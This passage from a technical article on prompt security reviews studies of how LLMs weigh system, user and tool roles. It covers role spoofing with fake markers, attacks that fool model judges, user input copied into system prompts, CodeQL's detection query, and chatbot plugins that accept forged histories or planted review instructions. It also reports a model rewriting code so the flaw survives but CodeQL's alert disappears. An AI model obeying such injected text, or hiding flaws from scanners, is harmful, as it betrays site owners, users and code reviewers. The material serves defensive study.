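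The result also depended on whether the two conflicting lines were in the same message. When they were, replies followed the first line 72 to 95 percent of the time; when they were in separate messages, replies followed it 23 to 63 percent of the time. A developer whose line comes first can therefore lose that advantage by splitting the prompt into several messages. Whoever wrote the line that wasn't followed will seldom learn this from the reply, because at most 3 percent of replies mentioned or hedged about the conflict.

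These were plain one-line instructions rather than attacks, and the study tested no closed models. McCauley and colleagues' results suggest that the best closed models would do much better.

### Role markers are tokens too

The software that runs the model has the true role of every message, but the model has to infer it from the marker tokens. A chat role therefore works differently from an access control such as a file permission, where the operating system compares a user's identity with a list and no wording inside the file can change the outcome.

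Modern chat formats use reserved tokens for these markers. If a web page contains the written form of a marker, the software should split it into ordinary tokens, so the page cannot produce a real marker. A model could then reliably identify every role by finding the last real marker and reading the role name after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a two-layer network can do this.

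They then show that current models don't do it reliably. In role spoofing, an attacker makes part of a tool result look like a message from the user, by imitating both the markers and the way users write. Edelman and colleagues tested this in AgentDojo, a public environment for prompt injection tests, and in a simpler one of their own. Since models refuse some AgentDojo tasks whoever asks, the table also shows how often they did those tasks for the real user:

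| Model | AgentDojo: real user asks | AgentDojo: forged user asks | Simpler test: forged user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | not reported | not reported | 98.5% |

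In AgentDojo, a forged user message had almost as much influence as a real one on GPT-5.4, Opus 5 and both Gemini Pro models. These rates assume that the tool returns the attacker's text unescaped, which favors the attacker. Escaping is worth doing, but it doesn't reliably stop the attack. With the environment's usual output format, which escapes the text, the attack failed on Opus 5 but still worked on GPT-5.4 at 87 percent of the real user's rate. With a different escaped format, it worked on both, at 83 and 84 percent.

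Edelman and colleagues traced the failure to two kinds of misleading cue, content and structure. To test content, they pasted several real messages into a single message and asked the model who had sent a given passage. To test structure, they put imitation markers around random web text, so that only the structure could mislead. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content, and Gemini 3.6 Flash to fake structure. According to Gros and Gleave, Ye and colleagues had earlier found signs of the content problem inside models, where text in a user's style still registered mostly as user text even inside tool markers.

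After Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on misleading content, it named the right sender in every new test of that kind, but in none where the attack imitated Qwen's own markers. Training on fake markers helped the model with those attacks but not with misleading content.

Training against injection can also make a model mistake a genuine system message for untrusted text, which an access control would not do. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may for this reason ignore a system message placed right after a tool result.

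Software can use its own record of roles to help detect spoofing. Edelman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each token. If the classifier labels part of a tool result as anything other than tool output, the software can flag it. On two open models, this caught more than 99 percent of successful spoofs with no false alarms in the test data. The method can't catch injections that work without impersonating anyone, and it requires access to the model's internals, which most application developers lack.

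### Five ways to show a judge an untrusted answer

If tool messages have the least authority, a developer might put all untrusted text in one. Gros and Gleave tested this idea on model judges, which are models that grade text, often the output of other models. The developer writes a mock tool call into the conversation, as though the judge had requested the answer, and supplies the answer as the tool's result. They compared five layouts:

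- everything in one user message;
- the judge's instructions in the system role and the material in a user message;
- the same split, with the untrusted answer in a mock tool call;
- the system and user split, with a warning not to trust the answer;
- the mock tool call, with a similar warning in the system message and the tool's description.

An attacker model wrote a text meant to win a good grade without answering the question, saw how it did on 20 questions, and revised it over seven rounds. Gros and Gleave repeated this 18 times for each layout and tried the best text from each run on 60 new questions. The table gives average attack success when the judge had to mark school mathematics answers right or wrong:

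| Judge | One user message | System and user | Mock tool call | System and user, warning | Mock tool call, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50% | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
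| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

The mock tool call without a warning did worst or nearly worst on every judge. Moving the instructions to the system role helped only on Gemma, though the runs varied so widely that these smaller differences may be noise. The warning made a large difference for GPT-5.4, but only outside the tool call.

Gros and Gleave also had judges score answers from 1 to 10 and choose between two answers. Across all three tasks, they made 60 comparisons between a tool layout and one without a tool. The tool layout was clearly more vulnerable in 29 and clearly safer in one, with no clear difference in the other 30.

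A likely explanation is that the hierarchy ranks instructions, while a judge also has to assess whether claims are true. Many successful attacks included a claim that someone had already verified the answer. Tool results in training data are usually accurate, so a model may learn to treat them as true even as it learns not to follow instructions in them. Gros and Gleave offer this as speculation, but it fits the results well.

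Most of these judges ran without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with moderate reasoning, the success rate against the mock tool call fell from 97 to 27 percent. They did not let the attacker adapt to the new setting, so the true success rate is probably higher.

### Where correct roles help

Roles still help. When Laddha and colleagues put the developer's line last, gpt-oss followed it in 88 percent of conflicts if it was in the developer role, compared with 54 to 63 percent if the same labeled words were in a user message. The improvement that Guo and colleagues obtained through training also benefits only applications that assign roles correctly. Gros and Gleave cite an older test of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, in which untrusted data was in a dummy tool's output and a simple attack worked 1 percent of the time. A later section gives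 attack rates by role for website chatbots.

If the developer role gives the developer's instructions more weight on gpt-oss, it should do the same for an attacker's instructions that the code has copied there. This risk alone makes it worth putting text in the correct role, even on models where the system role offers little protection.

### Beliefs about roles

This list leaves aside the belief that system prompts stay secret, which audits of app stores test directly.

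| Belief | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The API checks that the developer wrote the system message. | False | The application's code sets the role, whoever wrote the words. |
| Outside text in a system message gains the developer's authority. | True | Anthropic warns developers of exactly this. |
| System instructions outrank user text. | Partly true | Models kept the system's rule in 85 percent of conflicts in the tests by McCauley and colleagues, but Qwen models usually followed a later line in those by Laddha and colleagues. |
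| The latest system message wins. | Partly true | OpenAI and Anthropic both document this rule for the application's instructions, but Qwen 3.5 rejects a late system message. |
| A web page cannot forge a role marker. | Partly true | Software can keep out the real token, but imitations fooled every model that Edelman and colleagues tested. |
| A model that resists users also resists tool results. | Partly true | The two scores usually rise together, but Grok 4.20 scored 93 percent on one and 61 percent on the other. |
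| Untrusted text is always safer in a tool message. | False | Mock tool calls clearly helped in one of the 60 comparisons by Gros and Gleave and clearly hurt in 29. |
| Warning the model about untrusted text helps. | Partly true | It helped on average against tool results, but did almost nothing for some models. |
| A model will mention that it has dropped an instruction. | False | At most 3 percent of replies did so in the tests by Laddha and colleagues. |
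| With correct roles, untrusted text cannot override the developer. | False | Correct roles make this less likely on some models and rule it out on none of those tested. |

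## User input inside the system prompt

An application has this flaw if it writes user-controlled data into the system prompt, a developer message or a tool description. The shoe shop's bot, for example, copies the customer's display name into its system prompt. Tool descriptions, which specify what each tool does and when to call it, are easy to overlook.

When a developer puts user input in the system prompt, the user writes part of the message, but the developer still chooses its role. A user who forges the conversation history also chooses the role.

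### The display name, flawed and corrected

Here is the shoe shop's prompt again, without the history and the reviews:

```python
# Flawed: the customer writes part of the system prompt
messages = [
    {"role": "system", "content":
        "You are the support assistant of an online shoe shop. "
        f"The customer's name is {customer.display_name}. "
        "To look up an order, reply with one SQL query only."},
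    {"role": "user", "content": req["question"]}]
```

A customer can add a sentence of instructions after the name in the display name field. That sentence then appears in the system prompt between two sentences written by the shop, and nothing marks where the name ends.

A model that ranks the system message above the user's will resist the customer's sentence in the question but may obey it in the name, because the name is part of the system message. If the model ignores roles, the customer gains almost nothing by putting the sentence in the name instead of the question. The flaw therefore matters most on the models with the best training against injection.

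The usual correction moves the name to the customer's own role:

```python
# Corrected: the name arrives under the customer's role
messages = [
    {"role": "system", "content":
        "You are the support assistant of an online shoe shop. "
        "The first user message holds the customer's display name. "
        "Use it only as a name. "
        "To look up an order, reply with one SQL query only."},
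    {"role": "user", "content": f"Display name: {customer.display_name}"},
    {"role": "user", "content": req["question"]}]
```

The shop could also have the program print a greeting with the name above the reply, without sending the name to the model. The bot needs the name only for the greeting, so it would lose no functionality, and this is the only version in which the name cannot influence the model.

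### How CodeQL looks for the flaw

CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis engine, turns a program's code into a database and runs queries over it, each written to find one kind of weakness. The help page for one query, *System prompt injection*, defines the flaw much as above and links it to CWE-1427. In its example, a web server takes a persona from the request URL and adds it to a system message that begins "You are a helpful assistant."

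The query uses taint analysis. Its sources are values that come from outside the program, such as a form field or a parameter in a web address. CodeQL follows each value through assignments, function calls and string operations. For library functions, it relies on hand-written summaries of how data passes through them instead of reading their code (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026, *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*). If a function has no summary, CodeQL stops following the value there.

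The sinks took more work, because each provider's SDK (the library that programs use to call its models) accepts prompts differently. The query's developer, a CodeQL contributor known by a username, set out the design in June 2026 in pull request 21953, a proposed change to CodeQL's code. BazookaMusic (2026), in *[Javascript] Prompt Injection queries*, divides the sinks into two kinds, system prompts and user prompts. These are the main ones in the JavaScript work and its proposed Python version:

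| SDK | System-prompt sinks | User-prompt sinks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | System and developer messages; instructions for Realtime (voice) sessions | User messages; video prompts; the legacy completions prompt |
| OpenAI Agents | Agent instructions; descriptions of tools and of handoffs to other agents | The input to a run |
| Anthropic | The separate `system` field | User messages; the legacy completions prompt |
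| Google GenAI | System instructions, including cached ones | Prompts and other contents, including cached ones |
| LangChain | System messages | User messages |
| OpenRouter | System messages | User messages |

Anthropic's `system` field is easy to recognize because it holds only the system prompt. OpenAI's chat call passes system and user text through the same function and `content` field, so a rule that matched only the function would flag every user's question. The query therefore checks the `role` next to each `content`. This check also covers the assistant role, and the tests for the Python version include assistant messages among the cases of system-prompt injection.

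This works only if the role is visible in the code. When the shop's function appends `req["history"]`, the browser supplies the roles at run time, so the filter can't check them.

OpenAI's legacy completions call takes a single string, with no separate roles. GitHub first classified that string as a system prompt and later reclassified it as a user prompt. The system-prompt query therefore doesn't cover programs from the davinci-003 period, even if they paste user input straight into the developer's instructions.

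The query stops tracking user input once the code checks it against a fixed list of permitted values. For system prompts, the query keeps tracking input that has passed through a guardrail, which screens input for attacks before the main model sees it. BazookaMusic argues that guardrails are non-deterministic, so passing user input into a system prompt is a bad pattern even with one. For user prompts, the query accepts OpenAI's guardrails library as a safeguard, though BazookaMusic concedes that a developer could misconfigure the library or that it might not cover a particular attack.

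### Two queries and their release dates

User text in a system prompt is nearly always a mistake, but programs are often designed to put it in a user message. GitHub therefore gives the system-prompt query a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and rates its precision as high, so it runs in CodeQL's standard suites. BazookaMusic rated the user-prompt query's precision as low and kept it out of those suites. The user-prompt query is more useful for showing developers every route by which outside data reaches a prompt.

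GitHub began with an experimental query for Python, listed in *CodeQL 2.24.1 (2026-02-05)* (2026), that did not yet separate the two kinds of prompt. *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026) added a JavaScript and TypeScript query for system prompts. According to GitHub's announcement of version 2.26.0, new versions reach users of code scanning on github.com automatically, so projects that already scanned their JavaScript there got the new check.

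In June, BazookaMusic proposed a Python version in pull request 22008, to replace the experimental query with the same pair, and the request was still open in mid-July. Neither GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1 (2026-07-15)* (2026) nor GitHub's September summary of version 2.26.4 (2026) lists it. Researchers therefore can't use the finished query on the large public collections of prompts, because it supports only JavaScript and TypeScript and the collections contain only Python.

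### What the trial runs found

For JavaScript, BazookaMusic reports a low number of false positives but gives no counts in the pull request. The Python proposal has them. BazookaMusic (2026), in *Prompt injection detection for python*, ran both queries on public repositories and had a language model, "opus", read the source code behind each alert:

| Verdict | System-prompt alerts | User-prompt alerts |
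|---|---|---|
| Real flow | 2 | 82 |
| Real flow, with a check that CodeQL does not recognize | 1 | 0 |
| False alarm | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 83 |

(The itemized list contains only 82 user-prompt alerts, so one is missing or miscounted.)

Precision in the summary is 98.8 percent, or 85 of 86 alerts. The grading rules counted an alert as correct if the path from source to prompt existed, even if the developer had intended it, so the figure doesn't show how many alerts were flaws. In most of the user-prompt alerts, someone types a question into a box and the program sends it to the model under the user's role, which is correct code by the authority test.

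The alerts are also concentrated in a few projects. One repository of copied demo apps produced 38 of them, and a research assistant program produced 17, because one user question reaches 17 places in its code. The only false alarm came from Ego-R1, which has two unrelated classes called `GPT`. CodeQL mistook one for the other and reported a path that the program never takes.

Of the three system-prompt alerts, two come from NewsBlur, a news reader. Its users can describe the stories they want it to pick out, and the program copies the description into Anthropic's `system` field. The same form field feeds one classifier for text and another for images, hence two alerts. The only check is a limit of 500 characters, which leaves plenty of room for instructions. (The database tool Vanna.AI also put a user's question in a system message, with worse results, as a later section describes.)

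The third alert comes from blog2video, which checks a page layout's identifier and then puts it into its system prompt. The model graded this alert a "concern" but still counted it as correct, while BazookaMusic calls it a false positive. The system-prompt query was therefore right three times out of three by the model's count and two out of three by BazookaMusic's, but three alerts are too few to support a rating of "high".

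Calculating a rate for the flaw would require the number of system prompts that CodeQL examined, or at least the number of repositories. The summary gives neither, so dividing 3 by 86 does not produce that rate. It lists 16 repositories with at least one alert, two of which had user input in a system prompt.

### Hard cases

Suppose the shop lets customers choose a language and writes the choice into the system prompt. If the program accepts only the codes `en`, `fr` and `de`, there is no flaw, because the customer can only choose among three sentences the developer wrote. GitHub recommends this kind of fixed list where user input must influence a system prompt. Its corrected example for tool descriptions also uses one, with the permitted topics written into the description in advance.

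Restricting the characters in an input gives weaker protection than requiring the input to match a list of allowed values. In blog2video, some requests must match a pattern that allows lowercase letters, digits and underscores, and others must name a known layout. The grading model rated injection through this field as implausible, and it probably is. But underscores can replace spaces, so the pattern would allow an entire sentence unless something else limits the length.

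A persona is harder to judge. A company may sell hosted chatbots and let each paying customer write the persona for their own bot. The customer is then the bot's operator and is entitled to instruct it, so a persona in the system prompt is not a flaw in itself. It becomes a flaw if the bot can do things the customer is not allowed to do, such as search other customers' files, and only the company's instructions in the same prompt forbid them. CodeQL would report the code in either case, because it traces data flow, which does not show what the customer's contract allows. NewsBlur's use may be harmless if a description affects only the stories shown to the user who wrote it.

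In GitHub's persona example, the persona value comes from the web address. Anyone who writes a link can choose the persona for the people who click on it, so the "user input" in the system prompt may come from someone other than the person using the bot.

Stored data can also separate the person who wrote part of a prompt from the person using the assistant. If the shop builds a second assistant for its staff, the system prompt might include the name of the customer whose complaint an employee is reading. The customer entered that name weeks ago, and it is now part of the instructions to the employee's assistant. This is plainly a flaw, and a worse one than the original, because the employee's assistant can probably do more than the customer's.

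Stored data is also harder for static analysis to catch, because the tool has to connect the request that saved the name with the later code that reads it. CodeQL made this connection at least once in the Python trial. PostHog, a product analytics company, receives transcripts of user interviews, stores them in a database and later puts them in a user message for GPT-4.1 mini, and CodeQL reported the whole path. The shop's original function also receives `customer` as an existing record, so an alert there would depend on the same kind of connection.

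In the last case, an attacker could supply a template file instead of text to be inserted into one. Eclipse Theia is an open-source platform for building code editors. Versions before 1.71.0 automatically loaded prompt template files from the project a programmer had opened, and these files could extend or replace the system prompts of its AI agents. An attacker could publish a repository with such a file and wait for someone to open it. Combined with other features, this could lead to stolen data or commands running on the programmer's computer. GCVE reproduces the record, CVE-2026-46580, which was published on 18 June 2026 with a severity of 8.4 out of 10 and no known exploitation.

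A team may want its agent to follow house rules, so it is reasonable to let a project supply its own prompts. Theia's mistake was to load the files before the user had decided to trust the project. That gave the repository's author the authority of Theia's developers, which makes it a flaw of this kind under the authority test. The record lists CWE-1427 too, alongside CWE-829, the inclusion of functionality from an untrusted source. The CodeQL query would probably miss the flaw because the text comes from a file on disk rather than a web request. GitHub offers a separate AI-based scan for indirect prompt injection in AI applications.

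### Whether moving the text to the user role fixes the flaw

GitHub's help page marks the version with the persona in a user message as "GOOD". According to a comment in the code, the model then treats the persona as user content and not as a trusted instruction. This is reasonable because the developer is responsible for telling the model truthfully who wrote what, and the corrected code does so. The application then benefits whenever the provider trains the model to respect roles better. Such training could not help the flawed version, because even a model that ranked roles perfectly would give the attacker's text the highest rank the application can assign.

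Part of the argument against it comes from GitHub's own documentation, which presents the same construction as the fix for one weakness and as an example of another. The help text for the user-prompt query warns that unsanitized data in a user message can still override instructions, expose private context or set off tool calls. Its flawed example is a user message that reads "Summarize the following topic: " followed by the user's text. The corrected persona has the same form, a short label followed by whatever the user typed.

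The corrected persona example has another problem. Its system message tells the model to adopt the persona but never to follow any other instructions in it. A persona is itself an instruction, so the model has to decide where the persona ends and the "other instructions" begin. The shop's display name is easier to handle because a name isn't an instruction.

The correction could even backfire on some models. The Qwen models described in the previous section mostly followed whichever line came later, and the correction puts the customer's text after the shop's. No one appears to have tested this on real applications, so it remains a guess, but it is a good reason to test the correction on the model the application uses.

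Moving the text out of the system prompt fixes the construction flaw when the person who wrote it is also the user in that conversation, but it only reduces the risk of injection, by an amount that depends on the model. For stored text written by someone else, moving it doesn't fix the construction flaw, for the same reason as with the shop's reviews. Restricting the input to a fixed list and leaving the text out are the two measures that don't depend on the model, and at least one of them is possible for most names, languages and page layouts.

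AutoGPT, another project in the Python trial, sends its own extraction instructions and a new user's answers to onboarding questions in one user message. That role is appropriate for the answers, but it gives the developer's instructions no more authority than the answers have. The fix here is to move the instructions into the system role, rather than to move user input out of it.

### Rewrites that hide a flaw from CodeQL

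Precision does not measure how many flaws a tool misses. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues tested how easily a code change could stop CodeQL from detecting a flaw it had already found. They started with 172 vulnerable data flows that CodeQL detected in real JavaScript packages. For each one, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 the alert and asked it three times to rewrite one function so that the code stayed vulnerable, the change looked like routine maintenance, and the alert disappeared. The model had no access to CodeQL's queries or library summaries. One author checked every result by hand, and a second rechecked all the successes.

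At least one of the three rewrites hid the flaw for 26.2 percent of the flows, at about 51 cents per hidden flow. In one case, the original function built a shell command by adding strings together. The rewrite put the pieces in a list and joined them with a vertical bar, which produces the same command. CodeQL's summary for that query covered joining only with a single space, so CodeQL stopped tracking the data and no longer raised the alert.

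All 70 successful rewrites exploited gaps in CodeQL's summaries of library functions, and 64 used functions that CodeQL already partly covered. One gap, in the standard function for parsing web addresses, accounted for 43 rewrites. All the gaps remained in CodeQL 2.27.3, the current version at the time. The rewrites also hid the flaw from a separately built taint analyzer in 74 percent of the cases where that analyzer could detect the original flow.

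The rewrites looked harmless, but the model made them to silence the alert. When Cao and colleagues gave it the same functions and asked only for tidier code, with no mention of an alert, none of the 516 attempts hid a flaw. Ordinary refactoring therefore seems to pose only a small danger. The larger danger is that a programmer or coding assistant will keep editing until the scan comes back clean and treat that as proof of a fix.

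The test covered file paths, shell commands and web page scripts, but not the prompt injection query. That query still depends on the same kind of summaries, and programs build prompts by joining strings. The query has also had at least one gap of its own. The first draft of the Python version looked for OpenRouter calls under a function name that the official SDK does not use. Its tests used the same wrong name, so they could not reveal the error, and BazookaMusic found it only by checking the SDK's source code.

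Any count of CodeQL alerts is therefore a minimum. A repository with no alerts may have no user input in its system prompts, or it may use an SDK, language or string function that the query does not cover. A fall in alerts from one year to the next would be weak evidence that developers had improved. Adding 26 percent to a count would not correct it, because that figure measures how often a determined rewriter could hide a known flaw. The sample contained only flows that CodeQL had already caught, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many it misses.

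## Forged histories and scraped text in website chatbots

Like the shoe shop's bot, chatbots on thousands of real websites have accepted conversation histories that a visitor could forge.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 plugins that let a site's owner set up a customer service chatbot with little or no programming. They found two flaws. The first is unauthenticated history, in which the server accepts a conversation from the browser without checking that its messages are genuine. This lets a visitor tamper with their own conversation, but not with anyone else's. The second is misplaced content, in which the plugin copies text from the website into the prompt and gives strangers' words, such as product reviews, a role their authors should not have. An attacker can post a review, and the chatbot may read it whenever another customer asks about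 the product.

### Finding the plugins on live sites

Kaya and colleagues chose seven plugins for WordPress, a system for building websites, and ten commercial plugins that work on any site. To find sites that use them, they searched the August 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the traces that each plugin leaves in a page's HTML. They found 10,417 sites in that release and 17,474 in the April 2025 release.

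The site counts include chatbots that left a trace in the HTML but don't work. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites in September 2024, 125 had a chatbot that answered. On many of the others, the owner had run out of OpenAI credit. The counts therefore overstate the number of working chatbots by about 60%.

The sample leaves out larger services such as Zendesk and Intercom, which Kaya and colleagues expected to have fewer of these problems. It still includes local governments, universities and 783 of the million most popular sites.

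### Conversations stored in the browser

To keep track of a conversation, three of the plugins hold a connection open for the whole chat, and six store the conversation on a server. The other eight leave it in the visitor's browser, which sends some or all of it back with each new question. None of the eight checked whether the returned messages were genuine.

All eight plugins accepted forged assistant messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages. The model receives the forged system message alongside the owner's real one, and nothing in the input shows which is real. The owner is unlikely to notice, because none of the plugins showed the forged messages in its dashboard.

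The eight plugins ran on about 7,800 of the 10,417 sites, which Kaya and colleagues round to 8,000. If the share of working chatbots was the same as in the spot check, about 5,000 of these sites had one. Two plugins, labeled P1 and P2 in the study, account for most of the total. P1 is a commercial plugin on 4,000 sites, and P2 is a WordPress plugin on 2,400. *Wild Chatbots*, an earlier poster from the same group by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, reported over 1,500 sites.

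A visitor who rewrites their own earlier questions in the chat history gains nothing, since they could have typed the new version in the first place. But a forged assistant message can make it look as though the bot has already agreed to an unrelated task, and the model may then carry on with it. By the authority test, the flaw is that the visitor can write under a role other than "user". Someone who runs a chat program on their own computer with their own API key is both operator and user, so they may edit any message.

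### System prompts from 300 live chatbots

Kaya and colleagues tested forged histories by trying to extract the system prompts of 300 randomly chosen chatbots that used P1. A plain user request worked 1 percent of the time, a forged system message 56 percent, and a forged assistant message 55 percent. At least one of the two forgeries worked on 219 of the 300 chatbots.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the role because the wording changed too. The plain request only asked for the system prompt, whereas the forged messages also claimed that engineers were debugging the chatbot. The laboratory tests described below are better evidence of the role's effect because they keep the wording nearly constant.

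The researchers had no originals to compare with the replies, so they counted a success if at least three sentences read like instructions to a chatbot. A model could have made such sentences up. But 31 percent of the extracted prompts were exact copies of a template that the researchers already knew, and 76 percent contained most of one, so the bulk of them were probably genuine. This also means that the leaks revealed few secrets. (A later section covers the extraction of system prompts from app stores.)

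### How reviews get into the prompt

Most plugins include a scraper, which collects the text of the site's pages so that the bot can answer questions about the owner's products. The plugin splits this text into fragments, finds the ones that best match a visitor's question and adds them to the prompt. Some plugins scrape the site again on a schedule, and P2 can also copy the page the visitor is reading straight into the prompt.

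The scrapers mostly discard a page's HTML structure and keep all the visible text. The structure is what separates a product description from the reviews below it, so the plugin loses track of who wrote what. In local tests, 15 of the 17 plugins scraped third-party text along with the owner's. These are the roles they gave it, with site counts added up from the figures for each plugin:

| Role given to scraped text | Plugins | Sites using them, April 2025 |
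|---|---|---|
| System | 7 | about 12,900 |
| Assistant | 4 | about 2,800 |
| User | 3 | about 1,100 |
| Tool | 1 | about 560 |

So about three-quarters of the sites used a plugin that puts scraped text in the system role, although not every owner will have turned the scraper on. The only plugin that uses the tool role relies on OpenAI's own retrieval tool. If the scraped text includes reviews, the other 14 plugins have a construction flaw by the authority test, because a reviewer's words should not appear in a role meant for the owner, the bot or the customer.

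The roles are more certain for six of the plugins, because Kaya and colleagues read them in OpenAI's logs. For the other nine, including P1, they set up their own chatbot, told it to disclose its messages and asked it which role a passage had come from. They took the majority answer across five products. Models can misjudge roles, as the spoofing tests by Edelman and colleagues showed, so a few of these answers may be wrong.

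The habit also appears outside plugins. In a Google developer forum post, *Multiple system prompt messages not supported by Gemini OpenAI compatibility*, MasihS describes adding retrieved text to conversations as extra system messages. MasihS complains only that Gemini had started to ignore all but the latest one.

### Thirteen shops in a hundred

Kaya and colleagues wanted to know how often reviews already reached live chatbots. Because planting text on other people's sites would have been unethical, they used existing reviews. They randomly sampled 100 online shops with working P1 chatbots, 36 of which displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages. They asked the chatbots on those 36 sites about particular complaints, such as why a named customer was unhappy with a product.

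Thirteen of the 100 bots answered with details from the reviews, which is 36 percent of the shops that displayed reviews. The true rate is probably higher, since the researchers asked each bot at most five questions and several bots refused to discuss customers. Strangers' text can also reach a site through routes such as guest posts and social media feeds. But the figure covers a single plugin, and because the sample is small, the share among all such shops could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 21 percent.

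If a bot repeats a complaint from a review, its input includes review text, but this doesn't show whether it would obey an instruction in a review. The 13 shops may never have had a malicious review.

A shop that scrapes its own pages into its chatbot's system prompt can also introduce the flaw later, without changing the chatbot, by allowing comments on those pages.

### Testing forged messages in the laboratory

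To measure how much the role matters, Kaya and colleagues built a local chatbot that copied the plugins' behavior and acted as a sales agent for a water bottle maker. They ran it on 11 models from 2024 and 2025: five from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini), three Claude models and three Gemini models. All have since been superseded, so the rates describe that generation.

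The attacker had one of three aims. The first was to make the bot reveal its system prompt. The second was to make it write computer code, which is unrelated to bottles and costs the site's owner money. The third was to misuse a tool that notifies staff on Slack, a workplace chat service, when a customer mentions certain topics. The attacker tried to make the bot post a link of their choice through it to a channel that the whole company reads, as a phisher might.

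The owner's system prompt came in three versions. The loose version resembled a template found in 36 percent of the prompts extracted from live sites. A strict version, based on one found in 33 percent, told the bot to refuse tasks outside its role, and a third version added an explicit ban on coding. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on the OpenAI models, averaged over ten runs per model:

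| Attacker's aim | Owner's system prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | User message only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Loose | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Strict | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Strict, bans coding | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Write code | Loose | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| Write code | Strict | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| Write code | Strict, bans coding | 24% | 0% | 0% |
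| Misuse the tool | Loose | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| Misuse the tool | Strict | 40% | 34% | 0% |
| Misuse the tool | Strict, bans coding | 60% | 36% | 2% |

On these models, attacks sent as user messages almost always failed, but nearly the same words often succeeded in a forged system message. A plugin that accepted forged roles therefore let attackers bypass protection that the model would otherwise have provided.

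Stricter system prompts helped against the coding attack. The explicit ban cut the success rate of forged system messages from 98 to 24 percent and that of forged assistant messages to zero. It did not affect whether a forged message could extract the system prompt.

Tool misuse rose as the prompts became stricter, but this is weak evidence that strict prompts make matters worse, because the result depends on very few models. Successful attacks on GPT-4o rose from none in ten runs to ten, and on GPT-4.1 from one to ten, while on GPT-4.1 mini they fell from four to none. Attacks on a given model tended to succeed or fail in nearly all ten runs, so the repeats add little, and each percentage mainly reflects five models' responses to one wording. Kaya and colleagues reasonably conclude that a prompt about staying in role doesn't protect the separate instructions that tell the bot when to use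 a tool.

The Claude and Gemini models could not receive forged system messages, because their APIs accepted only one system prompt at the time, but attackers could still forge assistant messages. On the Claude models, these raised the rate of tool misuse from 33–40 percent to 73–100 percent, depending on the system prompt. On the Gemini models, an ordinary user message already made the bot misuse the tool in every run, so forging messages could not raise the rate further.

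### Testing a planted review

In the misplaced content case, the attack came from a product review rather than from the customer. The customer asked about a bottle, and the plugin retrieved a fragment of the product page that included the review. The review contained instructions for the bot to search the web for a rival brand and show the customer links to it.

Kaya and colleagues put the fragment in five different places, with and without tags that marked it as data. These are the success rates with the strict system prompt. The number before the slash is without tags and the number after it is with them:

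| Where the retrieved text went | OpenAI models | Claude models | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 24% / 14% | 30% / 23% | 53% / 63% |
| Separate system message | 24% / 2% | not possible | not possible |
| Assistant message | 14% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 13% / 63% |
| User message | 30% / 28% | 7% / 0% | 83% / 67% |
| Tool message | 6% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 13% / 33% |

The tool role was safest or tied for safest in every column. P2 and two other WordPress plugins instead add retrieved text to the end of the system prompt, and P1 probably does too. Claude Sonnet 4, the newest of the Claude models, obeyed the untagged review in nine runs out of ten when it was at the end of the system prompt and in none when it was in a tool message. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 never obeyed it in the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues suggest that more advanced models are better at following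 whatever instructions the system prompt contains. If so, adding retrieved text there will become riskier as models improve.

The user role did no better than the system role on the OpenAI models and was the worst choice on Gemini without tags. This makes sense because the attacker wanted a web search about another brand, which a customer is entitled to request. The review therefore needed only the customer's authority to succeed, and the shoe shop's bot gives its reviews that authority.

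Kaya and colleagues describe tags as a moderate protection that plugins should adopt as standard. Their results support this for the OpenAI models, but tags made the Gemini models more vulnerable in three of the four positions. A website owner would need to test tags on the model their chatbot uses.

This doesn't contradict Gros and Gleave, who found that their model judges were usually easier to fool through tool messages. Many of the texts that fooled the judges made false claims, whereas the planted review contains an instruction.

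None of these figures is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best of five wordings for each aim and did not adapt it to each model. In a smaller follow-up, a blunter instruction sometimes worked about four times as often in the planted-review tests. However, newer models have improved, and some that McCauley and colleagues tested in 2026 resisted nearly every conflicting instruction in a tool result.

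### Whether this is a distribution shift

Kaya and colleagues argue that models learn to rank roles from examples in which attacks arrive in a low role, and that plugins with unauthenticated history break this pattern. An attacker can change one word in the request, from "user" to "system", and produce an input unlike anything the model was trained to resist. They call this a distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. As a result, a defense can perform well in the provider's tests but fail on a real website.

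The practical warning is right, but the explanation fits only some of the results. A model that obeys a forged system message is behaving as it was trained to. More training examples could not teach it to reject the forgery, because only the plugin can check which messages it created.

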